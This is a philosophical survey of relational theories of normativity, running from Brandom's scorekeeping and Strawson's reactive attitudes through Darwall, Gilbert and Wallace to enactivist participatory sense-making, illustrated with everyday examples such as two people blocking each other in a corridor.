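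Claudine Verheggen distinguishes two ways language might be social. On a communitarian view, speakers must mean by their words what some community means by them. On her own interpersonal view, they must have used some words to communicate with someone else, but the two need not share a language. She builds on Donald Davidson's idea of *triangulation*, in which two speakers respond to each other and to an object in front of them. If they disagree about whether it is a cat, they can look again, and a majority vote would not settle the question. This resembles Dumouchel's point that a relationship needs a third thing, and it handles shared error better than Kripke's view does. It doesn't help with circularity, and Verheggen doesn't intend it to. She holds that nobody can explain standards of correctness without assuming that the speakers are already committed to some.

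### Norms implicit in practice

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom accepts that people cannot follow every rule by consulting a further rule. He also denies that a norm is a regularity in behaviour, since any stretch of behaviour shows many regularities. He concludes that the most basic norms are *implicit in practice*, meaning that people treat some performances as correct and others as incorrect before anybody can state a rule.

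One of his illustrations is a community in which people must show a certain kind of leaf before entering a hut. The rule can be in force without anyone stating it. If a man enters without a leaf, the others might beat him with sticks or bar him from the weekly festival.

In *Making it Implicit*, Hattiangadi (2003) identifies three layers in Brandom's explanation. A *normative status*, such as being obliged or permitted to do something, depends on people attributing it to one another. They attribute it through practical attitudes, that is, by treating someone as obliged or permitted. At the most basic level, having such an attitude consists in being willing to impose sanctions.

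The two statuses that matter most in conversation are *commitment* and *entitlement*. People who make a claim acquire a commitment, and they are entitled to it if they can justify it. Brandom (2018) describes claiming as exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible, and adds that entitlement is always open to question. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it and what is incompatible with it. Someone who calls a ball red is committed to its being coloured, and cannot at the same time be entitled to call it blue all over. Speakers often have commitments they haven't noticed because they haven't thought through what follows from their claims.

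Brandom calls the activity of tracking all this *scorekeeping*. Each participant keeps track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including their own.

Suppose Daniel tells Ruth that the meeting room is free at three. A moment later she remembers that the sales team has booked it. Their scores might develop as follows.

| What happens | Ruth's score | Daniel's score |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel claims that the room is free | Daniel is committed to this and, by default, entitled to it | The same |
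| Ruth objects that the sales team has booked it | Daniel is still committed but no longer entitled; Ruth is committed and entitled to her objection | Daniel is committed and entitled; Ruth is committed to her objection but not entitled to it |
| Daniel replies that the sales team cancelled this morning | Daniel is entitled again; Ruth has lost her entitlement | Unchanged |
| Ruth withdraws her objection and accepts that the room is free | Both are committed and entitled, Ruth on Daniel's word | The same |

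When Ruth contradicts Daniel, she also puts pressure on him to defend his claim or withdraw it, and his reply puts the same pressure on her. Once she has accepted his word, she may repeat the claim to Leila and, if Leila doubts it, refer her to Daniel. After Ruth's objection the two scores differ, and no official scorekeeper decides between them.

### Recognition

For this to work, Ruth has to treat Daniel as someone who can give reasons, and he has to treat her as someone whose objections count. Brandom takes this idea from G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), in which people become self-conscious agents by recognising one another.

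Brandom's reading begins with a puzzle about how I can bind myself. If only my own judgment determines whether I have kept a commitment, I can excuse myself whenever I like, so I'm not bound at all. If only other people's judgment determines it, I am under their control. *Reciprocal recognition* divides the authority between us. Brandom's example is a woman who wants to be a good chess player. She can decide whom she counts as good, but those people then decide whether she is good too. If she counts everyone who knows how the pieces move, she will easily win their recognition, but it won't be worth much.

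Hegel contrasts this with a master who forces a servant to acknowledge him. Since the master does not regard the servant as someone whose judgment counts, the servant's acknowledgement cannot give the master the standing he wants. This lets Brandom distinguish a bully who has got his way from a person with authority, which Dumouchel's theory could not do. It also explains what is missing when a mafia boss orders his neighbours to paint their doors blue. But people who recognise each other can still ignore others. Two thieves can respect each other's judgment and hold each other to a fair division of the loot while giving no weight to the objections of the man they robbed.

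### The dilemma about sanctions

Brandom's account faces its hardest problem at its most basic level, where it has to explain how people come to have concepts. Hattiangadi imagines John pointing at something and telling Emma that it is red, when neither of them has any concepts yet. On Brandom's account, Emma attributes a commitment to John by becoming disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. Somebody later punishes John, and the account has to explain what the punishment was for.

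Emma may have sanctioned John for misusing "red". But her dispositions could also fit a rule on which "red" applies to red things until next year and to blue things afterwards. Brandom cannot reply that Emma *thinks* John misused the word, since having that thought already requires concepts. If sanctions are only blows, they are more behaviour for the sceptic to reinterpret. For example, if we added all of Ruth's reproaches to the record of Daniel's hundred replies, the record would still fit the rule "reproach Daniel for any late reply to the first hundred messages".

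Brandom allows that some sanctions are themselves normative. Barring a man from the festival, for example, takes away an entitlement rather than only making his life unpleasant. Even a beating can be undeserved. Brandom's phrase for this is "norms all the way down". This avoids reducing norms to regularities, but sanctions were supposed to help explain normative statuses, and the explanation now relies on those statuses.

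In *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, Kiesselbach accepts the circle but denies that it is vicious. He suggests that several agents' attitudes can validate one another. A theorist who calls one of those attitudes correct is taking up an attitude of the same kind, not describing the practice from outside. Kiesselbach admits that some circularity remains. *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) answers Hattiangadi differently. It revises the usual understanding of Brandom's sanctions and gives Brandom's theory an expressivist reading, which focuses on what normative language is for rather than what it describes.

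Whether the circularity matters depends on what the account is meant to do. A dictionary defines words using other words, which is useful to anyone who already knows some of the language. Similarly, Brandom can explain how commitments, entitlements and challenges relate to one another for people who already have norms. He does not claim to reduce norms to anything else. But he also wanted the basic practices to require only abilities that creatures could plausibly have before language, and Hattiangadi's objection targets this ambition. Mutual validation does not explain how John and Emma could have made the first norm.

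Hannah Ginsborg's rival account makes the same kind of assumption but assumes less. She proposes that someone means plus if they are disposed to give sums and take their answers to be appropriate, and they need not grasp a rule that makes the answers so. Ginsborg treats this sense of appropriateness as basic and independent of other people. If Brandom may start from unexplained norms between people, it is not obvious why Ginsborg may not start from unexplained normative attitudes in one person. However, her view has trouble with error, because Smith presumably takes 28 to be an appropriate answer to 19 + 19, just as other people take 38 to be.

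### Observers and participants

A relational account needs more than people who watch and evaluate one another. In *Reconstructing Intersubjective Norms*, Trafford (2017) argues, following Jürgen Habermas, that Brandom's scorekeeper is a detached observer who checks utterances, not a listener from whom the speaker expects an answer. He also thinks that Brandom ends up relying on the community to determine what words mean, and that this makes the account conservative. If meaning depends on the inferences everybody draws, the others can tell a dissenter that she has failed to understand the word. In a whaling town where everyone else infers "fish" from "whale", for example, they could say this to someone who denies that whales are fish.

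Trafford is right that scorekeeping does not require interaction. Ruth could keep score of an argument between two strangers on a train without joining in. But she would have to join in to challenge them, and they could not recognise her authority if they didn't know she was listening. Challenge and recognition are the relational parts of Brandom's account.

The charge of conservatism is weaker. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom criticises theories in which the community judges its members, partly because they leave no room for the community to be wrong. He starts instead from the relation between an "I" and a "thou". Every scorekeeper distinguishes what others think they are committed to from what, in the scorekeeper's view, they are really committed to. The woman in the whaling town can apply this distinction to all her neighbours and count them all as mistaken.

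This is better than Kripke's treatment of error, but it doesn't explain what makes her right. Her neighbours count her as mistaken too, and no score is official. In the whale case, Brandom can say that the neighbours committed themselves to a claim about certain animals, whose anatomy determines whether it is true. Ruth and Daniel could be wrong about the meeting room in a similar way, if the sales team never cancelled. But the norm about evening replies has no subject independent of the two of them. If neither Ruth's score nor Daniel's records a breach, nothing else in Brandom's account seems to establish one, unless their earlier exchanges committed them to more than they now remember.

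Trafford instead builds norms out of coordination. Speakers often begin a sentence without a settled idea of what they mean, and let the listener's response help to complete it. He argues that many such adjustments make their dispositions fit together, and that norms are the resulting regularities along with people's recognition of them as appropriate. A person who corrects someone is also part of this process and may change through it. This account is close to Dumouchel's affective coordination and has the same problem, since a stable pattern is not yet a standard. If recognising a pattern as appropriate turns it into a standard, Trafford has to explain that recognition, and he faces the dilemma that troubled Brandom.

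Lo Presti also emphasises that norms change as people interact. When rush-hour traffic gets loud, two people talking in the street stand closer together, and the right distance between them becomes shorter. Cyclists may ignore a sign in a park until nobody minds. Lo Presti describes such change as non-linear and infers that nobody could understand a norm by calculating from its present state what it will require later. The mathematical part of this argument is too strong, because some non-linear equations have exact solutions, including the standard equation for a population whose growth levels off.

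His street example also shows how easily the sceptic's problem returns. The couple may have replaced one norm about distance with another, or they may have followed a single norm throughout, which was to stand close enough to hear. Their positions fit both descriptions, so we cannot tell from their movements alone whether a norm has changed.

On whether everyone can be wrong about a norm, Lo Presti holds that no social standard lies beyond all communities taken together, although people within them can always contest what everyone accepts. This is plausible for norms about how far apart people should stand, but it would not be plausible for addition, since everyone can agree on a sum and be wrong.

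### Learning to correct oneself

Satne (2014), in *Interaction and self-correction*, places interaction earlier, in the ability to notice one's own mistakes. She compares two ways of failing at a sum. In one, John has been adding correctly but then answers 171 instead of 181, so he is adding badly. In the other, he does not know what to do and shrugs, so he is not adding at all. Satne thinks a theory of concepts must explain this difference.

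Satne argues that theories based on causal dispositions cannot explain why John's answer of 171 is a mistake, because 171 may be the correct result of some other operation. She argues that theories based on interpretation, including Brandom's, also fail. They treat John's mistake as a mismatch between his answer and the one an interpreter would give, but a better interpretation could always remove the mismatch. They also assume an interpreter who already understands what error is.

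Her alternative is *sensitivity to correction*, a disposition to change how one applies a concept in response to another person's face-to-face approval or disapproval. If John revises his sum in response to a frown, then on this account he was adding and made a mistake. Infants respond to emotion in faces and voices long before they can attribute beliefs to anyone. Later they attend to objects together with adults and learn words for them. Eventually they can correct themselves when alone, by imagining how things look from other points of view.

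This is a promising way to connect Dumouchel's theory with norms. It uses the same materials, and it suggests how irritation could become correction, since the other person is disposed to treat it as correction. But a child who changes 171 to 181 because her mother frowns might also change 181 to 171 if her mother frowned at that. She would then be responding to her mother's approval and not to the rules of addition. Satne can reply that the mother follows those rules when she frowns, but then the mother is only teaching an existing standard, like the adults in Dumouchel's remark about correcting children. If neither had a standard, each would be adjusting to reactions that were not yet about whether anything was correct.

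Satne also holds that self-correction remains social when nobody else is present, because it depends on the idea that there are other perspectives. Blackburn's treatment of Crusoe suggests that even this may not require another person. He argues that Crusoe could interact with his own past self, for instance through signs he made earlier. Suppose Crusoe cuts a mark for every coconut he stores and recounts the pile the next morning. The old marks and the new count give him two perspectives on the same pile, and he can discover that he missed one by comparing them, although he didn't owe anyone the correct number.

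## Accountability and commitments between persons

Nobody has standing to complain if Crusoe miscounts his coconuts, but Ruth may have it if Daniel leaves her message unanswered. Several philosophers have tried to explain what gives her that standing. They write more than Brandom does about what one person may demand of another, and less about what makes the use of a word correct.

### Resentment and the quality of will

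In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) imagines one person treading on his hand by accident while trying to help him, and another doing it out of contempt or malice. The pain may be the same, but he will feel a resentment towards the second person that he doesn't feel towards the first. We are also grateful for a benefit that someone meant us to have, but not for one that was a side effect of their plans. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness *reactive attitudes*. They are responses to other people's *quality of will*, which is the goodwill, ill will or indifference they show us.

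Strawson's account allows for excuses, which were missing from the model in which A and B copied each other's last move. If A was hostile only because of a toothache, B could find this out and stop resenting A. Excuses such as "he didn't realise" and "he was pushed" similarly show that the injury was consistent with the goodwill we demand, without suggesting that the person is generally not answerable for what he does.

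Other pleas, for example that someone is only a child or is severely deluded, tend to make us take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We can fight or negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel or reason with him. Bransen (2008), in *Educatability*, gives the example of finding your office in a complete mess. You are angry with whoever did it until you learn that it was your three-year-old, your dog or the wind.

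Strawson also describes the indignation we feel on someone else's behalf and the guilt we feel about how we have treated others. He thinks these attitudes occur together in human beings. Someone who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignation for anybody else would be a "moral solipsist", and Strawson doubts that such a person is conceivable.

Strawson wanted to show that people would not have to stop holding one another responsible if *determinism* were true, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. He argues that we can criticise particular reactions from within the practice, but that the practice as a whole neither needs nor allows an outside justification. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* finds that neither of two common readings of this argument fits the text well. On the first, we are psychologically incapable of giving the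 practice up. On the second, the practice constitutes notions such as responsibility, so nobody can use those notions to judge the whole practice.

On the second reading, Strawson's theory is strongly relational, because responsibility exists only within the practice, as checkmate exists only within chess. But De Mesel points out in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* that Strawson later listed conditions for being responsible, including knowledge and the ability to do otherwise. If Daniel is responsible because he meets such conditions, Ruth recognises his responsibility when she resents him but does not create it.

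Strawson's view of demands also leaves room for an inner-state account. He writes that making the demand for goodwill "*is* the proneness to such attitudes". Ruth can be prone to resent people who ignore her before she has met Daniel. Her resentment is about what happens between them, but the demand could still consist in dispositions that each person has separately.

### The foot in the lift

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall gives demands a larger role in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose Daniel is standing on Ruth's foot in a crowded lift. She could tell him that he is causing pain and that pain is bad. This is a reason for him to move, but he could have learned it from a bystander, and it is equally a reason for anyone else who could shift his foot. She could instead demand that he get off, as someone entitled to demand it. Darwall calls this kind of reason *second-personal*.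 Daniel can accept it only if he accepts that Ruth has the authority to make the demand, and he must then accept that she may complain if he doesn't move.

When Ruth demands that Daniel get off her foot, she assumes that she has the authority to make the demand and that he can recognize it as valid and act on it for that reason. This means that he could make the same demand of himself. She would not need to assume this if she just wanted to frighten him off. Darwall argues that by making the demand, she treats them both as free and rational agents who are accountable to each other. A glare might move Daniel just as quickly, as part of the mutual adjustment that Dumouchel describes, but a demand also gives him a reason, which he can accept or dispute.

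Second-personal reasons depend on authority, not on how good the outcome would be. A review of *The Second Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who refuses makes a mistake and also, in some sense, wrongs the sergeant.

Expertise does not give someone authority of this kind. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if following that person's directives would help the other act better on the reasons they already have. Darwall replies in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that this is the wrong kind of reason for authority, because real authority makes people accountable for complying. If Ruth were brilliant with money, for instance, Daniel might be wise to do whatever she told him with his savings, but he would not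 owe her obedience.

However, in *Moral Obligation* (2022), Darwall grounds obligations in what people *can* legitimately demand of one another. Daniel ought to get off Ruth's foot even if she is too polite to mention it. His duty therefore rests on a standing relation of authority between persons, not on an actual exchange. The theory is relational in a broad sense, but it does not show that people create the duty by interacting.

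### Walking to the bank

Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher of social life, gives actual exchanges a larger role. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops on the way, Marta is in a position to demand an explanation, demand that he start walking again, and rebuke him, though she may choose to do none of these. He also needs her agreement to leave before they reach the bank. Two strangers walking to the same bank might adjust to each other's pace, but neither could complain if the other went a different way.

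In *Walking Together* (1990), Gilbert rejects two analyses in which José and Marta differ from the strangers because each has the personal goal that the two of them walk side by side. She argues that neither analysis explains their obligations or their right to rebuke each other. If José loses interest in the goal, Marta may be disappointed, but it doesn't follow that he has failed her.

Gilbert's own explanation is that the two have a *joint commitment*. This is a single commitment of both people, rather than a pair of personal ones, to act as far as possible as one body would. They create it when each expresses readiness to be committed and both know that this has happened. José can cancel his private plan to go swimming whenever he likes, but he cannot cancel the walk alone because he and Marta made that commitment together. Their obligations begin at the same moment, and if José breaks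 his, Marta may usually treat the commitment as void.

In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert extends the idea to agreements and to social conventions and rules. Interaction clearly grounds the norm here, since there would be no obligation if people hadn't expressed readiness to be committed. But it can be hard to tell whether they have. Ruth and Daniel, for example, never discussed their replies. They have a norm if their months of prompt answers expressed that readiness. Otherwise, they are like the friends at Imelda's Inn, who kept turning up for lunch but owed one another nothing.

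### Norms for two people

Some norms bind only the people who make them. Carassa and Colombetti, in *Interpersonal Responsibilities and Communicative Intentions*, call this part of social life *interpersonal reality*. For example, Claire holds a door open for David and smiles to mean "after you", and David smiles back in thanks. Claire is now responsible to David for keeping the door open until he is through. By contrast, people who endorse norms of etiquette think those norms also bind people who had no part in making them.

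A smile can do this because of the intentions behind it. Claire intends to take on the responsibility. She also intends David to recognise this intention, and his recognition to help create the responsibility. David accepts with a similar intention. If he doesn't notice her, no responsibility of this kind arises, however carefully she holds the door. Unlike mutual adjustment alone, this requires both people to intend to bind themselves and to make that intention plain to each other.

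In Carassa and Colombetti's terms, the debtor is the person who must act, and the creditor is the person who may demand the action. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. If Ann promises Bob that she will bring his sister ice wine from Canada and then forgets, his sister goes without the wine, but Ann has broken her promise to Bob.

They take much of their account from Gilbert but doubt that every such commitment is a commitment to do something "as a body". The phrase does not fit a tennis match or a duel, and it hides the differences between three ordinary cases.

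| Case | Responsibility | If there is a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bob promises Ann that he will smoke his cigars in the garden | Bob is responsible to Ann | Ann has no task of her own, though she should not sabotage his efforts |
| Ann will make dinner if Bob does the laundry | Each is responsible to the other for a separate task | If the washing powder has run out, only Bob has to get some |
| Ann and Bob agree to dance a tango | Each is responsible to the other for the whole dance | If Bob struggles with his part, Ann has a reason to help |

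Gilbert can say that Ann and Bob are jointly committed to upholding Bob's decision about the cigars. Carassa and Colombetti reply that this draws attention away from what Bob promised to do. Their own account requires only responsibilities between Ann and Bob, and treats joint activity as one thing such responsibilities can be about.

But they also hold that nobody can incur an interpersonal responsibility without intending to. This fits the example of the held door better than it fits an office habit. In Bonalumi and colleagues' story about Pam and the missed coffee break, nobody had meant to create an obligation, but participants were still more willing to say that she owed an explanation when the habit was longer. Carassa and Colombetti could classify whatever Pam owed as another kind of responsibility, since they accept that a person who causes damage by accident may owe compensation.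 In that case, their theory explains promises and held doors but leaves out many of the expectations that build up between people who see each other every day.

### What we owe to strangers

R. Jay Wallace's *The Moral Nexus* (2019) shows that a theory can describe every moral duty as a relation between persons without grounding any duty in interaction. Rahul Kumar (2020), in a review also titled *The Moral Nexus*, explains that Wallace takes promises as his model. A promise rules out conflicting plans rather than merely counting against them. It entitles the other person to expect performance and to resent or forgive a breach. It also requires the promisor in particular to act, so he may not break his word in order to spend the time persuading several other people to keep theirs.

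Wallace claims that all duties of right and wrong between persons have these features, even when the two people have no prior connection. On his view, someone who steps on a stranger's gouty toe wrongs her, although they have never had any dealings. Many philosophers think instead that someone can owe a duty to another only if the two already have some connection, such as a promise, a friendship or a debt. Wallace doesn't think that a shared humanity supplies this connection between strangers. He treats the relation between a duty and the matching claim as basic and doesn't try to explain it in other terms.

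The stranger has a claim because she has an interest in how her own life goes. Wallace adapts a method from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to work out what people may demand of each other. We compare the most serious objection anyone has to permitting some conduct with the most serious objection anyone has to forbidding it. The stranger has a much stronger objection to people stepping on her toe than they have to walking round it. This reasoning involves no exchange between them, and one of Wallace's chapters is called "Relational Requirements without Relational Foundations". His theory is thus relational about the content of morality but not about its ground.

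Wallace holds that we can wrong human beings who never become able to think about norms, as well as higher animals capable of structured protest. He rejects *voluntarism*, which grounds obligations in agents' recognition of authoritative demands, partly because it cannot include everyone to whom people owe something.

Kumar doubts that every duty between persons matches somebody's claim. Affluent people ought to help relieve poverty, but each can choose how to help and whom. Wallace replies that everyone in need has a claim that each affluent person contribute a fair share. Kumar finds it implausible that a person who gives nothing wrongs them all. He thinks they may still hold that person to account, because nobody could justify the refusal to them. If Kumar is right, people can be entitled to blame someone who owed them nothing in particular. But his view comes no closer than Wallace's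 to grounding morality in interaction, since it rests on reasons that people have whether or not they ever state them.

### Authority before the demand

Darwall's theory has trouble explaining what Daniel owes Ruth before she tells him to get off her foot. If her demand is what obliges him to move, he was doing nothing wrong until she made it. If he was already obliged, it is unclear what reason her demand added. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* presses a dilemma along these lines, arguing that two of Darwall's central claims are in tension: that addressing people gives them reasons they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way.

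Darwall can escape the first horn by appealing to what Ruth *could* legitimately demand. But a demand is legitimate only if the person making it has the authority to make it. A passer-by who demands Daniel's umbrella does not create a duty to hand it over, because he lacks that authority. Ruth's demands therefore cannot explain her authority over her foot, since their legitimacy depends on it.

One reply is that Darwall never meant to derive authority from anything else. He says that valid demands, authority, accountability and second-personal reasons form a circle of ideas that each imply the others. Like Brandom's account, the circle shows how the ideas are connected but not how anyone came to have authority.

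Darwall's more ambitious reply is that people commit themselves to one another's authority whenever they make demands. He used an interview with 3:16 AM, *From the Second Person*, as an example. By sending him questions, the interviewer presupposed some standing to ask them and expected him to see this as a reason to answer. Similarly, Darwall thinks, anyone who addresses a demand to another person is committed to the view that the two are accountable to each other as free and rational agents.

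Metapsychology's review of Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* expresses doubt that such a presupposition is enough, because people can presuppose things that are false. An astrologer cannot sincerely advise clients about their careers without presupposing that the planets influence those careers, but the planets have no such influence. At most, Darwall has shown that Daniel would be inconsistent if he made demands on other people while denying Ruth's authority to make demands on him. But Ruth would have the same complaint about her foot against a man who never demanded anything from anyone.

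The same problem arises for agreements. Carassa and Colombetti quote Darwall's argument that people can bind themselves to each other only if they already regard each other as having the standing to do so. They accept this, and distinguish particular obligations from the power to create them. When Ann and Bob agree to dance tonight, their interaction grounds what Ann owes Bob, but their power to make agreements comes from somewhere else.

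Gilbert's account, as Carassa and Colombetti read it, needs no such prior standing. If so, it is the stronger relational theory, because two people could make a norm without relying on an earlier one. Her idea that nobody can cancel alone what two people made together explains why José can't release himself, but only if a commitment binds until someone cancels it. Her defender could say that private decisions also bind in this way, since a man who decides to go swimming but stays home without changing his mind has gone wrong by his own standards. That is plausible, but it means that joint commitment depends on a kind of normativity that a person can have alone.

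### Unjust terms

Two people can also make a norm that is unfair to one of them. Suppose Ruth agrees to do all the weekend work because she is afraid of losing her job, and Daniel knows this. Both intend the arrangement, and both know that they do. Carassa and Colombetti hold that two agents can create *any* interpersonal responsibility if both intend it, at least as far as they fully recognise each other as persons. This qualification lets Carassa and Colombetti reject the arrangement, because Daniel is exploiting Ruth's fear and not treating her as an equal partner. It is less clear that the qualification rules out an agreement that the two make in good faith, both believing that her weekends matter less than his.

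A norm made by agreement gives no protection to people outside the agreement. Suppose Ruth and Daniel promise each other that they will hide the best shifts from Leila, their new colleague. On one view, Daniel now owes Ruth his silence, but what he owes Leila matters more. Ruth could then rebuke him for telling Leila, and Leila could rebuke them both. This matches the way accomplices talk about betrayal. On another view, which fits Darwall better, Daniel owes Ruth nothing, because she never had the authority to demand that he help her cheat someone. On both views, the promise can be criticized by a standard that Ruth and Daniel did not make between them. Wallace can easily explain this standard, since Leila's interest in a fair share of the shifts gives her a claim against both of them.

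Strawson can stay closer to interaction by replying that Ruth and Daniel made their promise within a much wider practice, in which people feel indignation on behalf of others. Anyone who hears about the shifts may be indignant on Leila's behalf, and Ruth and Daniel would expect the same if someone cheated them. The standard that condemns their agreement would then come from the practice itself.

Strawson's account works less well when the whole practice ignores someone. He says that the general demand for goodwill extends "as we now think" to everyone, which suggests that people once drew it more narrowly. If making a demand is being prone to certain attitudes, slave owners who felt no indignation for slaves made no demand on their behalf. The slaves themselves did make a demand, since they resented their treatment, and Strawson allows people to criticise and redirect the attitudes of others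 from within the practice. But someone who has learned to accept contempt may no longer resent it. Whether she still has a claim then depends, on Strawson's view, on whether anybody else is prone to object for her, while on Wallace's view she has the same claim as before.

Those who cannot yet take part raise a similar difficulty. Strawson says that parents treat a young child partly as someone to train and partly as someone who can already answer for what she does, and that they gradually move from rehearsing accountability with her to actually holding her accountable. This describes well how a child enters the practice, but it doesn't explain why cruelty to a newborn already wrongs her, though she can't make demands or resent anything. Others could be indignant on her behalf, but Bransen asks where this would stop. If adults may speak for children and for people with Alzheimer's disease,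 they might also speak for apes, pets or domestic robots. He thinks that only those who already take part in the practice can decide whom to include, which would mean that an ape excluded by mistake depends on one of them to notice the error.

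## Enactive accounts: norms of organisms and norms of encounters

A newborn can't demand or resent anything, but milk is good for her and cold is bad for her, whatever anyone thinks. Supporters of *enactivism*, an approach to the mind that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in 1991, start from such facts. They hold that thinking is something living things do in dealing with their surroundings, and that standards of better and worse begin with life itself. Some add that an encounter between living things can have standards of its own. If they are right, a relational account could derive norms from biology without presupposing any norms.

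### What is good or bad for a living thing

A living cell's membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions repair it. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays, and if the membrane bursts, the chemicals drift apart. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, call a system *autonomous* if it is a network of processes that depend on one another and together keep the network going. Its existence is *precarious*, because each process would tend to run down without the rest.

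A cell has to take in food to survive, so its surroundings can be good or bad for it. A bacterium gets what it needs by swimming towards sugar, but dies if it swims towards poison. Enactivists call the way an organism regulates its interactions with the world according to such needs *sense-making*. The standard is the organism's own survival, and nobody has to apply it. If a new poison attracted every bacterium of some species, they would all be responding badly by this standard, even though they all responded in the same way.

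This norm doesn't depend on a judge, but it belongs to a single organism, and Crusoe could meet it or fail to meet it alone. It may not be a norm at all. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, so the burning and the melting depend on each other, but a flame that goes out has made no mistake. Enactivists reply that organisms, unlike flames, regulate themselves. Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2014), in *From participatory sense-making to language*, describe regulation as change aimed at satisfying a norm or constraint, or at achieving a goal. They then need to explain what it is for a bacterium to aim at something. A tendency to do what keeps it going isn't enough, because a flame also draws in the air it needs.

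People maintain more than their bodies. Pescador Canales and Mojica (2022), in *Making us Autonomous*, take up Varela's idea that a person has several "micro-identities", for example as a lawyer, a mother and a hiker. Each is a pattern of activity that lapses unless she keeps repeating it, so something can be good or bad for her as a hiker without affecting her survival. But a smoker's habit also keeps itself going, and that gives him no reason to think he ought to have another cigarette. Knowing what would sustain a pattern is therefore not enough to show that it is worth sustaining.

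### Two people in a corridor

De Jaegher and Di Paolo also apply the idea of autonomy to encounters. People often coordinate without trying to. In an experiment they cite, pairs of people swung pendulums and tried not to synchronise. They succeeded when they weren't looking at each other, but tended to synchronise when they were. Coordination alone doesn't make an encounter social, though. People at a crowded bus stop warm one another, but none of them is regulating the exchange of heat. De Jaegher and Di Paolo define a *social interaction* as an exchange in which at least two autonomous agents regulate how they affect each other. The exchange must also become a self-sustaining process, and none of the agents may lose their autonomy in it.

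Their main example is two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side at the same moment, so they are still face to face. They then both try the other side and block each other again. Each matching step leaves them in symmetrical positions, which makes another matching step likely. The pattern continues because both are trying to end it, and it breaks down only when something other than a sidestep disturbs the symmetry, for instance when one invites the other to go first.

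An exchange can also change what people mean. De Jaegher and Di Paolo discuss a video call in which a woman praises a presentation and, because of a delay on the line, hears only silence. She takes the silence for disagreement and adds that it was good "if you're into that kind of work". Her listener, who may have shared her enthusiasm at first, gives an equally lukewarm reply. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this *participatory sense-making*, in which the interaction affects how each person makes sense of things and can produce meanings that neither would have reached alone.

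According to Cuffari and colleagues, an encounter like the one in the corridor has an "interactive normativity", distinct from the norms of either person. An act can help keep the encounter going or fail to, regardless of what the two people think of it. By this standard, another matching sidestep would be a success and "after you" would be a failure. But "after you" is the right thing to say, and neither person would criticise the other for saying it. The corridor dance shows that a pattern can constrain two people against their wishes, but a constraint need not be a norm, since a locked door also constrains people.

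The comparison with organisms also fails in an important respect, because a bacterium acts in ways that keep it alive, while the corridor dance does not act at all. Only the two walkers act, and they are trying to get away. When the dance ends, no one has been harmed, and it would be odd to say that the dance itself has been harmed.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that the interaction can't be reduced to individual actions or intentions. This is true in the sense that neither person's habits alone would produce the dance. (Cuffari and colleagues also cite experiments in which pairs find each other by touch in a virtual space, though neither person can reliably tell their partner from a decoy.) But if both people sidestep when blocked, and both happen to start on the same side at the same speed, the dance follows. As in the earlier model of A and B, the facts about both individuals are enough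 to determine what happens.

Norms apply in the corridor, but the encounter did not create them. Colombetti and Torrance (2009), in *Emotion and ethics*, point out that two strangers in this position already expect each other not to push past and not to assume bad intentions. If one shoved the other aside, the other would have grounds for complaint. Colombetti and Torrance say that the encounter reaffirms and reinterprets such norms, which is plausible.

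### From giving to language

Cuffari and colleagues use the corridor only as a starting point. People who want to continue an encounter have to deal together with conflicts between their own aims and the way it is going. They need *social acts*, which take more than one person to perform. A mother who puts a shiny toy in front of her baby may catch the baby's attention, but the baby need not respond to *her*. If she holds the toy out and waits, she has begun to give it, and only the baby can complete the act by taking it.

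With repetition, offering and receiving become *partial acts* that fit together, and people learn which gestures can replace one another. A Westerner in Japan may reach for a business card with one hand, as he would at home. This is disrespectful because his host is offering it with both hands, and he has to learn to take it the same way. Cuffari and colleagues argue that speaking develops from social acts of this kind. They use *languaging* to mean a form of social activity in which people regulate both themselves and the interaction. Their argument is a series of conceptual steps, each offering one way to resolve a tension left by the step before, and they do not present it as a history of how language arose. It can therefore show that language might be continuous with simpler encounters, but not that it developed from them.

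Giving is a better example for a relational account than the corridor. An offer can succeed or fail, and we can't explain what success is without mentioning the other person's acceptance. But a baby who turns away from the toy has done nothing wrong. The man who takes the card with one hand has made a mistake, but the custom he broke existed before he arrived, so his host is teaching him a norm. Even if the custom grew out of earlier exchanges, we would still need to know when using one hand became wrong and not just unusual.

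### Emotion and blame

Colombetti and Torrance argue that participatory sense-making always involves emotion, because even a simple organism finds things attractive or repellent. (Giovanna Colombetti is not the Colombetti who wrote with Carassa about interpersonal responsibilities.) They borrow the term *sensing-in* from the philosopher Edith Stein for our immediate awareness of others as beings who feel. For example, we see a hand resting on a table differently from the book beside it. Unlike Dumouchel, they allow that feelings can be individual experiences, but they think an encounter changes those feelings as it unfolds.

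They apply this to ethics with a case from a handbook for carers. Audrey has advanced dementia and can say only a few phrases. At one meal, a care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window, and Audrey searches for a face. Later that day, an untrained young volunteer sits close to her, holds her gaze, and gives her sips of tea while both of them smile. Colombetti and Torrance recommend attending first to the interaction, whereas many moral theories would have us blame the assistant and praise the volunteer. In the unhappy meal, Audrey's search for contact and the assistant's avoidance of it reinforced each other. Audrey and the volunteer achieved the happy encounter together.

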